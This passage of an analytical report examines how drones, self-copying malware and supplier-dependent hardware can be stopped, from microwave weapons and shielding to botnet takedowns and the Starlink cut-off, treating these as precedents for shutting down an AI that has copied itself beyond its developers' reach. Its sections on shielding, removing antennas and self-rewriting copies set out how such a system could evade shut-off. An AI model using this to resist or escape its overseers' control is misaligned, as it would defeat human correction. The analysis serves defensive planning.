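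Slow recovery has a weakness that the article does not fully address. If a weapon must have 30 seconds of uninterrupted good data before it may engage, a one-second burst of jamming every 30 seconds can keep it from ever engaging. The jammer would transmit about 3 per cent of the time and would be hard to locate. Oktenli considers a related objection, that an enemy could create a safe zone by jamming continuously, and replies that the weapon would keep some functions and might still attack some targets if several onboard sensors agreed. That is a good answer for a reconnaissance drone or a reusable aircraft. But when a single-use FPV drone is diving at a vehicle, losing permission to engage for 30 seconds usually means wasting the drone, so an army at war has a strong reason to reject the rule.

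### Who chooses the target

With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a particular vehicle and the software only steers the drone towards it. A drone that chooses its own targets receives an area and perhaps a list of permitted objects, and its software decides which to attack. The difference matters for control because a pilot who has chosen the vehicle knows what the drone will try to hit, even after losing contact.

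Drones were reportedly choosing their own targets by May 2025. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described Russian drones with video-processing computers that flew in groups of two to six and reportedly selected and attacked targets without an operator's approval. The Institute for the Study of War cited reports of 30 to 50 launches a day, but treated these as tests and concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Around the same time, Ukraine announced a carrier drone that could release two FPV drones to find and strike targets on their own up to 300 kilometres away. It was uncertain how independently either system worked.

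The change since then seems to have been gradual. In September 2026, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI was helping drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator. In November, activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that armed drones that strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but were not widely used. By then, terminal guidance was cheap enough for a $500 drone.

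In Ukrainian forces, a person makes the decision to attack, and operators can override the autonomous functions. CSIS describes this as current practice, not a legal rule. When it published its study, Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy. Because Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, its officers wanted as much useful autonomy as possible in every function except the decision to attack. CSIS expects that people may later move from approving each attack to supervising from a higher level. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean that a person must approve each target.

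International rules on lethal autonomous weapons are still at an early stage. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the chair, Julien Thöni, described this as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument. It is not yet decided whether the instrument will be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a text.

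Drones in this war can change substantially in two years. Cable drones became a serious threat within a few months of first being seen, and onboard guidance became a feature of cheap drones within about two and a half years of Ukraine's first demonstrations. A rule requiring a person to choose each target would be hard to verify, because the same camera and chip can follow a vehicle that a pilot has marked or search for one unaided. Only the software differs, and manufacturers have good reason to encrypt it.

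## Microwave weapons, electromagnetic pulse and shielded electronics

Cables and onboard vision help drones withstand jamming, but microwave weapons attack the drones' circuits directly. They don't need a link to jam or a receiver to deceive, so in principle they also work on a machine that doesn't communicate at all. Epirus (2026), an American manufacturer, released video of its Leonidas weapon disabling a fibre-optic drone at a US government test site in December 2025.

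David Stoudt, an industry adviser on electromagnetic weapons, argues in Scientific American's *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Era Faces a Growing Threat* that autonomous machines may be especially vulnerable because they rely on many sensors and a lot of onboard computing.

### How a field damages a circuit

An electric field pushes electrons through metal, which creates a voltage. In a short conductor lying along the field, the voltage is roughly the field strength times the length. The usual benchmark for a nuclear explosion high above the Earth is a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, gives the example of a conductor 1 centimetre long, which would pick up 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01). That is far more than the 3.3 volts or less that many chips run on.

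The voltage drives a current into any component connected to the conductor. A small excess current can corrupt a signal or reset a processor, while a large one can burn out the chip. A reset is enough to make a quadcopter fall while its flight computer restarts, but a machine on the ground may start again.

Electromagnetic energy can enter a system through an antenna, which engineers call front-door coupling, or through seams, plastic panels or unshielded wires, which they call back-door coupling. A fibre-optic drone has no control antenna, so a weapon that disables one probably does so through back-door coupling.

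The nuclear pulse begins when gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. Its first part, called E1, is very short and does the most damage to small electronics. E2 resembles lightning, and E3 is a slow disturbance that threatens power lines. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment connected to long cables is at greater risk.

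A bigger bomb does not strengthen the pulse much, because the E1 field levels off at around 50,000 volts per metre. An explosion less than 100 kilometres up can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer worked this out when assessing the pulse as a last resort against a rogue AI.

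A microwave beam, like a jammer's signal, loses power with the square of the distance. Power depends on the square of the field, so the field itself only halves when the distance doubles. In free space:

field in volts per metre ≈ √(30 × effective radiated power in watts) ÷ distance in metres

A microwave weapon's effective radiated power is its transmitter's power multiplied by the factor by which its antenna concentrates that power. Stoudt puts the typical range at one million to one trillion watts, which produces fields of about 5.5 to 5,500 volts per metre at 1 kilometre. The peak field of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse is nine times stronger than the top of that range.

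Microwaves can induce strong voltages in a drone's wiring because their wavelengths are close to its size. The Chinese Hurricane weapons reportedly work at 5 to 18 gigahertz (Suprani, Burke and Plantenga, 2026, *China drives forward to develop viable high-powered microwave weapons for counter-UAV warfare*), which corresponds to wavelengths of 6 to 1.7 centimetres. Conductors about half a wavelength long respond most strongly, as chaff strips do to radar. A billion-watt beam produces about 170 volts per metre at 1 kilometre. That would induce roughly 2.6 volts in a 1.5-centimetre circuit board track, close to the voltage of the signals it carries.

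The pulses need little energy because most last less than a millionth of a second. Suprani and colleagues cite a peak power of 2 billion watts for the Hurricane 3000. A pulse of that power and length contains at most 2,000 joules, about what a kettle uses in a second. This helps explain how THOR, a US Air Force prototype, can run from a wall plug, as the Air Force says it does.

### What shielding does to range

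A metal enclosure weakens the field inside it because the incoming field drives currents in the metal that largely cancel it there. Shielding of 20 decibels reduces the power to a hundredth and the field strength to a tenth. According to Vermeer, a windowless building with metal siding provides about that much. It would reduce the nuclear field from 50,000 to 5,000 volts per metre, and the voltage in the 1-centimetre conductor from 500 to 50.

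Shielding shortens the range of a beam weapon. If a weapon can disable an unshielded drone from 2 kilometres, a drone with 20 decibels of shielding has to come within 200 metres before the field inside it is as strong.

| Shielding, decibels | Field inside | Range of the weapon | Time for a drone at 60 km/h to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full strength | 2 km | 2 minutes |
| 6 | A half | 1 km | 1 minute |
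| 20 | A tenth | 200 m | 12 seconds |
| 40 | A hundredth | 20 m | About 1 second |

A microwave weapon with a range of 2 kilometres would need 100 times the power to keep that range against 20 decibels of shielding. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military university had reached 100 billion watts, 50 times the figure for the Hurricane 3000. With the same antenna, that increase would offset about 17 decibels of shielding.

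The field from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse has a maximum strength, so engineers can shield electronics against it to a fixed level. No fixed level is enough against a microwave weapon, because its crew can add power or wait until the drone is closer.

### Tests against drones

The most impressive American result comes from the manufacturer, Epirus (2025), which announced that Leonidas disabled all 61 drones flown against it on 26 August 2025, 49 of them with a single pulse. Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus’ Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst* reports that officials from several US services and foreign countries watched the test at Camp Atterbury in Indiana, and that Axios said it was the only news outlet invited. The 49 drones hit by a single pulse are closer to one trial than to 49, because they were all hit under the same conditions.

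Official and independent accounts give smaller numbers or none. *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles) reports that a US Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down all 12 drones in a swarm at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2026. The Army had also fired its version at swarms in the Philippines in April 2025, its first test in a tropical climate. *US Army, Philippine Air Force test counter-drone systems at Balikatan 2025* (Sandall, 2025) quotes an officer calling the test a success but does not give the number of drones.

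But Defense Daily's *In Recent DoD Counter-Drone Demo With HPM Systems* reports that weapons from Epirus, Leonardo DRS and Raytheon had varying degrees of success in an earlier Pentagon demonstration at Yuma, Arizona, according to the head of the test team.

British soldiers used a radio-wave weapon to bring down two drone swarms in a single engagement at Manorbier in Wales, and more than 100 drones over the whole series of trials. DE&S, the defence ministry's procurement branch, reported these figures in *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*. Each swarm had eight drones, according to The Next Web's *UK unleashes drone-zapping microwave weapon amid defence tech drive* (2025). DE&S does not say how many drones survived, so the success rate is unknown. It puts the weapon's range at up to 1 kilometre, and a sergeant who used the weapon said it would be a great asset with more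 range and power.

Thales, which led the weapon's development, tested an upgraded version called RapidDestroyer in April 2026. *Thales tests RapidDestroyer radio frequency weapon against quadcopters* (Barton, 2026) reports that it brought down 80 quadcopters, but they weighed only 1 kilogram each and it hit them one at a time. Thales said the ministry had not bought RapidDestroyer.

The Chinese figures come mostly from Norinco, the state-owned company that makes the Hurricane weapons. It claims a range of more than 3 kilometres against small drones for the Hurricane 3000, compared with up to 2 kilometres for Leonidas, according to The Star's *China’s powerful new microwave weapon system can destroy drone swarms within 3km* (2026). Suprani and colleagues found that 28 per cent of the patents filed between 2018 and 2024 mention electrical breakdown or heat stress, which suggests that the power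 strains the weapons' own components.

In November 2026 the Turkish company Aselsan announced that its Ejderha weapon had disabled 51 fibre-optic drones at once, according to Morales (2026), in *Defense firm’s EMP ‘Dragon’ weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously*. If this is accurate, it is much stronger evidence than Epirus's result with a single drone that a fibre-optic cable gives no protection against such weapons.

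All these tests took place on ranges or in exercises. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had used microwave weapons when the Jamestown Foundation's *Weaponizing the Electromagnetic Spectrum* appeared in 2025. In September 2026, Scoles still described directed-energy weapons, which include lasers, as having long been "more promise than combat reality". In *Invisible defender*, Dee, Fedina and colleagues (2025) advised Ukraine not to invest in them in the near term because they thought other defences would be available in affordable numbers sooner.

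The US Army seems to have reached a similar conclusion about its own version. It intended the weapon for short-range defence against drones of up to about 55 pounds (25 kilograms), which excludes the much heavier Shahed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC) System* (2026), the Army ordered four prototypes for $66.1 million and then two more, but plans no further purchases and apparently will not develop the weapon beyond prototypes. The Army is also testing Honey Badger, a microwave weapon it developed itself, according to Rozouvan's *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says* (2026).

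Leonidas may still get a longer trial, as the Pentagon chose it in October 2026 as one of four directed-energy weapons for a year-long pilot at US bases (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the programme, is sceptical of judging such weapons by their cost per shot alone. DE&S puts that cost at pence, but each of the Army's first four prototypes cost about $16.5 million, enough to buy 3,300 to 16,500 interceptor drones at Ukrainian prices. Mass production would presumably lower the price, but each weapon would still have to bring down many drones to pay for itself.

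### Shielding a building and shielding a drone

Engineers have known for decades how to protect electronics from strong electromagnetic fields. They put the equipment in a closed metal enclosure and seal the seams. Each wire that enters gets a filter, which passes the wanted current and diverts higher frequencies into the enclosure's metal wall. A surge protector does nothing at normal voltages but conducts any large excess away from the circuit. Optical fibre can replace copper for data because glass does not conduct electricity. The fibre enters through a metal tube too narrow for the waves to pass.

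The US military standard for ground communication sites that must survive a nuclear pulse, MIL-STD-188-125, requires 80 decibels of shielding over much of the radio spectrum, which would reduce a field of 50,000 volts per metre to 5. A permanent site can have welded steel walls and heavy filtered power lines, which a small drone cannot carry.

Metal shielding would add little weight to a drone, so the metal itself is not the main problem. If the flight computer and other main electronics fit in a box measuring 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres, an aluminium enclosure half a millimetre thick would weigh about 54 grams, less than the weight of a kilometre of the optical fibre that some drones already carry. Even kitchen foil would reflect nearly all the microwaves that hit it, because currents at these frequencies flow only in the outermost few thousandths of a millimetre of the metal.

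Most of the energy that gets in would come through openings in the shielding. At 10 gigahertz, a slot 1.5 centimetres long in a badly fitted lid lets microwaves through easily. The camera needs a window, which the maker could cover with fine metal mesh, though this would degrade the picture somewhat. A quadcopter's motors typically need twelve wires in total, each carrying a heavy current, so the maker would have to add bulky filters or run the wires through metal braid. The antenna is the hardest part to protect because it has to let radio signals in. A filter behind it can block other frequencies, but not a weapon that transmits on the same frequency as the wanted signal.

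Vermeer notes that modern electronics often include protection against static electricity, which also reduces the effect of a nuclear pulse, though by how much varies widely. The Jamestown Foundation describes Chinese research on shielding warships, aircraft and important facilities. Little public evidence shows that small drones are deliberately shielded. Suprani and colleagues write that microwaves penetrate the plastic and carbon fibre that drone makers commonly use, and the accounts of the Manorbier, Pershore and Philippine tests mention no shielding on the targets.

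Drone makers have had little reason to add shielding, since no enemy has used microwave weapons on their drones. For the same reason, nobody can yet measure how long it would take them to counter such weapons. Secrecy makes that time even harder to predict. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service wrote that most US microwave programmes were classified, which made outside examination "problematic" (FAS, *Army Directed Energy Weapons, and More from CRS*, 2018). The field strength at which a particular drone fails would be especially useful to its maker, who could then work out how much shielding to add.

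Stoudt warns that protection is much cheaper to design in from the start, and that attempts to add it later often fail. That may matter less for FPV drones, since each flies only once and makers redesign them every few months. Their operators also have cheaper options than shielding. Dee and colleagues point out that a microwave weapon needs a clear line of sight, so a drone could approach behind trees or buildings. Operators could also use artillery against the truck that carries the weapon.

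This cycle differs from the earlier ones because a drone can operate without its radio link but not without its circuits, so its maker cannot defeat the weapon by removing the part it attacks. Shielding is also harder to change than a frequency. But even modest shielding could reduce a microwave weapon's range from kilometres to a few hundred metres, so the weapon does not end the cycle. The most likely result is a contest between power and shielding that neither side wins outright.

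Shielding makes a machine harder for its owner to stop only if it leads the maker to remove the antenna. Cameras and processors can sit behind mesh and metal, but an antenna has to stay open to radio waves, so a maker who wants the best protection has a reason to leave it out. Stoudt's argument that autonomy makes machines more vulnerable is therefore only partly right. A drone that does all its own navigation and targeting has more electronics to protect, but it can do without an antenna, which is the hardest opening to close, and its owner then has no way to call it back.

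## Botnets and worms: disabling software that copies itself

A microwave beam can disable only the machines in front of it. A program that copies itself may be running on a million computers in a hundred countries, so destroying any one of them does almost nothing to stop it.

A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself, usually through a flaw in other software. A botnet is a network of infected computers that an attacker controls, generally without the owners noticing. Some botnets spread through worms and others through infected email attachments. Worms and botnets are the nearest precedent for stopping a program that runs in many places at once, as an AI system might if it had copied itself out of its developers' reach. The infected computers belong to hospitals, companies and families, so defenders have to stop the program without destroying the machines.

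Early botnets were vulnerable because every infected computer reported to one central server, so anyone who took over that server could disrupt the whole network (Krebs on Security, 2014). Operators responded by making the server harder to find or by doing without one.

### Conficker and the race for domain names

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Four weeks later the Conficker worm began infecting computers that lacked the patch. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, about 30 per cent of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009. The worm also switched off automatic updates and security software, which made it harder to remove.

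Each copy of the Conficker worm generated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them, so defenders had no fixed server address to block. The worm's operators could generate the same list, register one of the names and send instructions to the infected computers that contacted it. Researchers who had reverse-engineered the worm used the same method to register the names first. They pointed them at sinkholes, which are servers that record incoming connections and send no instructions.

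The security firm Support Intelligence began by registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. In February 2009, Microsoft, other security companies, and the organisations that manage domain names formed what became the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft announced the effort on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of Conficker's creators. Eight days later it received reports of a new version of the worm, which from 1 April would generate 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de), up from eight.

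The change multiplied the defenders' work by 200, while the attackers still needed only one unblocked domain name. Blocking 99.9 per cent of the list would have left 50 names open every day. Some national registries refused to block anything without a court order, and even a day's delay mattered because the list changed daily. Piscitello (2010) concluded in *Conficker Summary and Review* that blocking names "does not scale".

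Nearly everyone interviewed for the Rendon study thought the group had kept the botnet out of its authors' control. But the defenders made small errors twice in March, and the botnet's authors updated nearly a million machines. The updated copies could also pass files directly to one another. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that in April these copies received a program that sold fake anti-virus software for $50 to $100, and that close to a million people bought it.

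By the measure used for the military cases, Conficker's authors never fully countered the blocking, because they still could not reach most of the infected machines. The defenders could not use the link to order the copies to delete themselves either, because Conficker accepted only updates that carried its authors' digital signature. In October 2009 about seven million computers were still infected.

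### WannaCry and the domain its authors left in

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It struck hospitals across Britain on 12 May 2017, and by the next day it had hit computers in nearly 100 countries, according to DW's *Spread of global cyberattack curbed* (2017). On the afternoon of the 12th, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins ran a copy and saw it try to contact a domain that nobody owned. He registered it, as a matter of routine, to count the infections, as he recounts under the name MalwareTech in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

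The program exited if its call to that domain succeeded and encrypted files only if the call failed. Registering the name therefore stopped every new copy that could reach it, although at first nobody knew this. One colleague who read the code told Hutchins that the registration had triggered the encryption, while another researcher reported the opposite. Hutchins resolved the disagreement by running the worm twice on an isolated system, once with the domain reachable and once without.

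WannaCry's creators may have meant the check as a way to stop the worm in an emergency, but Hutchins thinks it was a clumsy way to detect researchers' test systems. Some of these systems respond to every request, even those to domains that do not exist, so a response from an unregistered domain would mean that someone was studying the program. Necurs, another malicious program, makes a similar check with five random domains, so registering one would not stop it. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that someone was bound to register WannaCry's domain, because researchers register such domains all the time.

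The domain did not restore files that were already encrypted, and it protected only computers that could reach it. Disconnecting an office from the internet, or shutting down the internet in a whole region, would have removed the protection, because the worm's call to the domain would have failed and the worm would have kept running.

The security researcher Matt Suiche reported on the blog msuiche (2017) that two new variants appeared within two days. One used a different domain, which Suiche registered. The other spread but could not encrypt anything because part of it was corrupted. Hutchins had warned that someone could remove the check, which would have taken far less effort than finding a new flaw in Windows.

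### GameOver Zeus and a network without a centre

GameOver Zeus, which appeared around September 2011, stole banking passwords. Infected computers received orders from one another, so there was no single server to seize. Researchers estimated it had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, and the FBI put the losses at more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

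Police and companies from more than ten countries acted together in late May 2014. With a US court's approval, they made the infected computers request orders from substitute servers. Two experts who took part would not tell Krebs on Security exactly which weaknesses they had used.

*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that July that all or nearly all the active infected machines were communicating only with the substitute server. CRN's *DOJ* reports that the number of infected machines fell 31 per cent, from 200,407 in June to 137,863 on 7 July. The machines had lost contact with the criminals within days, but more than two-thirds still carried the program a month later.

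On 10 July, about six weeks after the operation, researchers found a new version in spam emails. Sophos reports that the original network remained under the defenders' control, so the criminals had to start again with new victims. They had also replaced the decentralised design with a central server, which the new version looked for by trying 1,000 domain names a day, according to The Register (2014). The criminals may have stopped trusting a design that had just failed, or the older method may have been quicker to rebuild.

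### Emotet and the mass uninstall

Emotet spread through infected Word documents, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals. It infected 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, according to Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021). Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities in eight countries took control of Emotet's several hundred servers in January 2021 and redirected the infected computers to servers under their own control.

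The police then gained access to a server that distributed Emotet's updates and used it to deliver a file that cut the infected computers off from the operators. Conficker's digital signatures had prevented this tactic. On 25 April 2021 the police uninstalled Emotet from the infected machines. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes this as effectively wiping out the botnet.

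Emotet returned in mid-November, nine and a half months after the seizure and less than seven months after the uninstall. Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it had already infected. TrickBot had survived an October 2020 attempt to disrupt it, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who credit Emotet's return largely to the operators of Conti, a ransomware group that wanted it back.

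The removal was nearly complete, but the program came back without relying on any surviving copy. Some of the people behind it were still free, presumably with the source code, and a partner could supply them with infected computers. Ukrainian police had identified only two participants at the time of the takedown, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021).

### Two returns in 2025

An international operation in May 2025 removed 300 servers and 650 domains belonging to DanaBot, a malicious program that criminals rent. Researchers saw a new version on 10 November, six months later, according to ZeroFox.

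Lumma, which steals passwords and other data, recovered faster from a takedown the same month. Trend Micro found that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped slightly in May and returned to its usual level over June and July. Researchers had found hundreds of new control addresses within weeks of the takedown. According to SecurityWeek, Lumma's developer said that police could not seize one hacked server because it was in a country where they had no access.

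A few months later someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. According to Trend Micro, activity then fell markedly and many customers moved to rival programs, but business picked up again in the week of 20 October. Exposing the people seems to have hurt Lumma more than taking down its servers, though neither stopped it for long. Unlike Conficker, Lumma is not a worm, so its recovery depended on its operators and customers.

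### Which methods lasted

| Target | What the defenders did | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Registered or blocked its domains | Version with 200 times as many domains | Weeks |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Redirected its machines | New version, new victims | 6 weeks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Registered one domain | Variant with another domain | 2 days |
| Emotet, 2021 | Seized servers, then uninstalled it | New network built through TrickBot | 9½ months |
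| DanaBot, 2025 | Removed servers and domains | New version | 6 months |
| Lumma, 2025 | Disrupted its servers and domains | Usual number of targets | About 2 months |

The times are not strictly comparable, because most run to the first sighting of a new version, while Lumma's runs to a full recovery. A new version may have been tiny when it was first seen. Researchers tracking Emotet said in November 2021 that its new network did not seem very large. The table also leaves out botnets that never returned, which attract less attention, so it cannot show how often takedowns fail.

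Blocking a control link works only as long as someone maintains the block. The Conficker group was still blocking domain names more than a year after it began, and Hutchins had to keep WannaCry's domain running. Seizing GameOver Zeus's command system had a more lasting effect on the machines already infected, since the criminals did not get the original network back, but it did not stop them from building another.

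Removing the program from infected computers prevents anyone from reclaiming those copies. US authorities and their partners used this method against Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. But a clean computer can still be infected by a new version, as Emotet's return shows.

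Arrests ought to have the most lasting effect, because they remove the people who would write the next version, but these cases hardly test that. US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian accused of running GameOver Zeus, but the new version appeared the following month. Police arrested several people linked to Conficker's fake anti-virus business in 2011, but the worm's authors had already lost control of most of the botnet by then.

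### Infections that outlive their operators

Asghari and colleagues used Conficker's sinkhole records to study what happens to infected machines after the criminals abandon them. They followed 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted addresses by the hour rather than by the week because many internet providers change their customers' addresses, so one computer can appear under many addresses in a week.

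After the peak, the number of infected machines fell by a roughly constant percentage each year. The median across countries was 37 per cent, with about 23 per cent in the slowest and more than 50 per cent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At the median rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. Differences in wealth, technical development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous, but the neglected computers were open to other infections. About 15 per cent of the addresses in the GameOver Zeus sinkhole also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole, or 6 per cent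 in a stricter day-by-day comparison.

Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices, has not shrunk much. Its devices send orders directly to one another, and each carries a copy of the program to pass on. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced the program and stopped its network activity. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in a study from 2022, although many observers had thought the update ended Mozi.

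Half of the timed infections lasted less than 10.5 hours, and the average was about two days. If that average holds for the whole network, around 6,000 new infections a day must be replacing the ones that end. The network also has a stable core of 83 devices that stayed active throughout the measurements, and 71 per cent of the other devices listed at least one of them as a contact. Removing the core might break up communication, but the remaining copies could still infect new devices.

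### The arithmetic of surviving copies

Suppose 1,000 copies of a program are running, and defenders have a 99 per cent chance of removing each one, independently of the rest. On average, ten copies survive. The chance of removing all of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, which is about 0.004 per cent, or one in 23,000.

| Chance of removing each copy, per cent | Average number of survivors | Chance of removing all 1,000, per cent |
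|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10 | 0.004 |
| 99.9 | 1 | 37 |
| 99.99 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 99.999 | 0.01 | 99 |

Copies that survive a takedown matter if they can spread. Ten copies that double in number every week will be back above 1,000 in under seven weeks. A single copy would take ten weeks, so reducing the survivors from ten to one gains the defenders only about three weeks.

But defenders do not always have to find every copy. A worm grows only if each copy infects, on average, more than one other computer before someone removes it. If patching reduces that average to one half, ten surviving copies will infect about ten more computers in total before the worm dies out. Conficker's long decline suggests an average below one, while Mozi's steady population suggests an average close to one. Patching vulnerable computers can therefore be more useful than hunting for the last few copies.

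The calculation also changes if all the copies share a dependency. Suppose all 1,000 check one domain, as copies of WannaCry did, and defenders have a 99 per cent chance of taking control of it. The average number of survivors is still ten, because there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 survive. But the chance of stopping every copy is now 99 per cent instead of 0.004 per cent. An attacker can remove this advantage by releasing a few copies without the check, since taking control of the domain won't stop those copies.

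Real copies fall somewhere in between. Copies that run the same code share its flaws, which let police redirect even a network as scattered as GameOver Zeus. A failure by defenders can also affect many copies at once, for example when one country's registry refuses to block any domain names.

### The people behind the adaptation

In all these cases, people designed the response to the takedown. Conficker's developers multiplied the domain names after defenders began blocking them, and analysts quoted by Piscitello called the new version "a direct retort". Emotet could change its code automatically to get past virus scanners, but it did not create a new control link when the police took its servers, and its operators and their partners rebuilt it.

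The Mozi botnet comes closest to a test of what self-copying software does without its operators. It kept spreading but did not adapt. Throughout the measurements, Mohammed and colleagues found the same five versions of the code and the same five sets of instructions, and the newest flaw Mozi exploited dated from 2022.

A program that could rewrite itself would weaken several of the defenders' methods. Arresting its authors would no longer prevent the next version, and seizing a server might only delay the copies until they set up another link. People took about six weeks to produce the new version of GameOver Zeus, while software could work on a new version continuously and on many machines at once. If the copies changed in different ways, they would also share fewer flaws, and the chance of stopping them all together would fall from the 99 per cent case towards the 0.004 per cent case.

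Changing the code is also risky for the program. An altered copy can easily break, like the WannaCry variant that could not encrypt anything, and copies that change too much may no longer be able to communicate with one another. An advanced AI model also needs far more memory and computing power than the routers on which Mozi survives have, which limits where it could hide.

Criminals and spies are already using AI for parts of this work. In late 2025 CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reported on a China-linked espionage campaign that used AI agents against thirty organisations. Breaking into a computer takes some of the same skills as regaining access after losing it. But the campaign is not evidence that a program can recover from a takedown by itself, because people ran it and could replace whatever defenders shut off.

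A small program could also avoid the hardware problem by sending its requests to a large AI model in someone else's data centre. All the copies would then depend on that model, and its supplier could cut them off together.

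## Shut-off by the supplier: Starlink terminals and AI chips

If a machine cannot run without its supplier's network or permission, the supplier can stop it by withholding them. This counts as shut-off even when the user is an enemy who obtained the machine illegally. The supplier may not have to overpower a signal, as a jammer does, or find a way into servers, as police fighting a botnet do. In February 2026 the American company SpaceX used its power as a supplier against the Russian army, which had come to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Some researchers want a similar power over the chips that run AI.

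### An enemy among the customers

Starlink does not work inside Russia, and SpaceX has never officially sold it there. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown*, the Russians acquired terminals through shell companies in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and used them in Ukraine, where the network worked. By the end of 2023, the Russians were using the terminals for communications at fixed positions, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026). The terminals are hard to jam because they point up at the satellites, while a jammer's signal usually comes from near the ground.

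In late 2025 the Russians began mounting Starlink terminals on drones. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of 30 kilometres. With Starlink, Russian pilots could use it against trucks on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). On 26 January a faster model, the BM-35, circled over Kyiv for several hours.

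Ukraine's defence ministry contacted SpaceX within hours of the first reports of such flights, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine is Securing Starlink Access*. On 1 February SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the steps against unauthorised Russian use "have worked", TechSpot reported. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to that day, but soldiers at the front noticed Russian ground terminals failing on the evening of 4 February. The most likely explanation is that SpaceX first restricted fast-moving terminals, which stopped the drones, and disconnected the others a few days later.

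### Telling users apart

A speed limit was the quickest way to separate drones from other users. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, puts the limit at 90 km/h. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak put it at 70 km/h in Kitachayev's *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* (2026). Either limit would stop a BM-35, which flies at 150 to 200 km/h. But other reconnaissance drones fly at 40 to 60 km/h, according to a Russian blogger cited by the Institute for the Study of War, which is below both limits. A speed limit also doesn't block a stationary terminal in a trench.

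Ukraine therefore also introduced a whitelist of permitted terminals. The government compiles it, and SpaceX refuses service in Ukraine to any terminal not on it. Owners had to submit the terminal's kit number and unique identifier, and their account number if they had one, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Countering russian drones*. Military units registered through DELTA, an army data system, and businesses through a government website. Civilians had to go to a service centre with an identity document, and anyone with several terminals had to bring them all.

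Ukraine's whitelist blocked every unregistered Starlink terminal, so Ukraine did not need to identify the Russian ones. The defenders against the Conficker worm, by contrast, had to block every domain name on a list that the worm's creators kept lengthening.

This approach also cut off Ukrainians who had not registered in time. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification* told owners to allow up to 48 hours because officials were adding terminals in batches. Russian strikes had left many service centres on backup power, and queues formed early in the morning. Owners could not check whether their terminal was on the list, and the ministry would not yet explain how to appeal a block. Even registered civilian terminals worked only when stationary or moving slowly.

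Some Ukrainian military units lost their connection too. "We have problems, and they have a catastrophe," the military spokesman Viktor Trehubov told Gwara Media (2026). Ukrainian units could solve their problem by registering, though this meant a delay of a few days.

### What the Russian army lost

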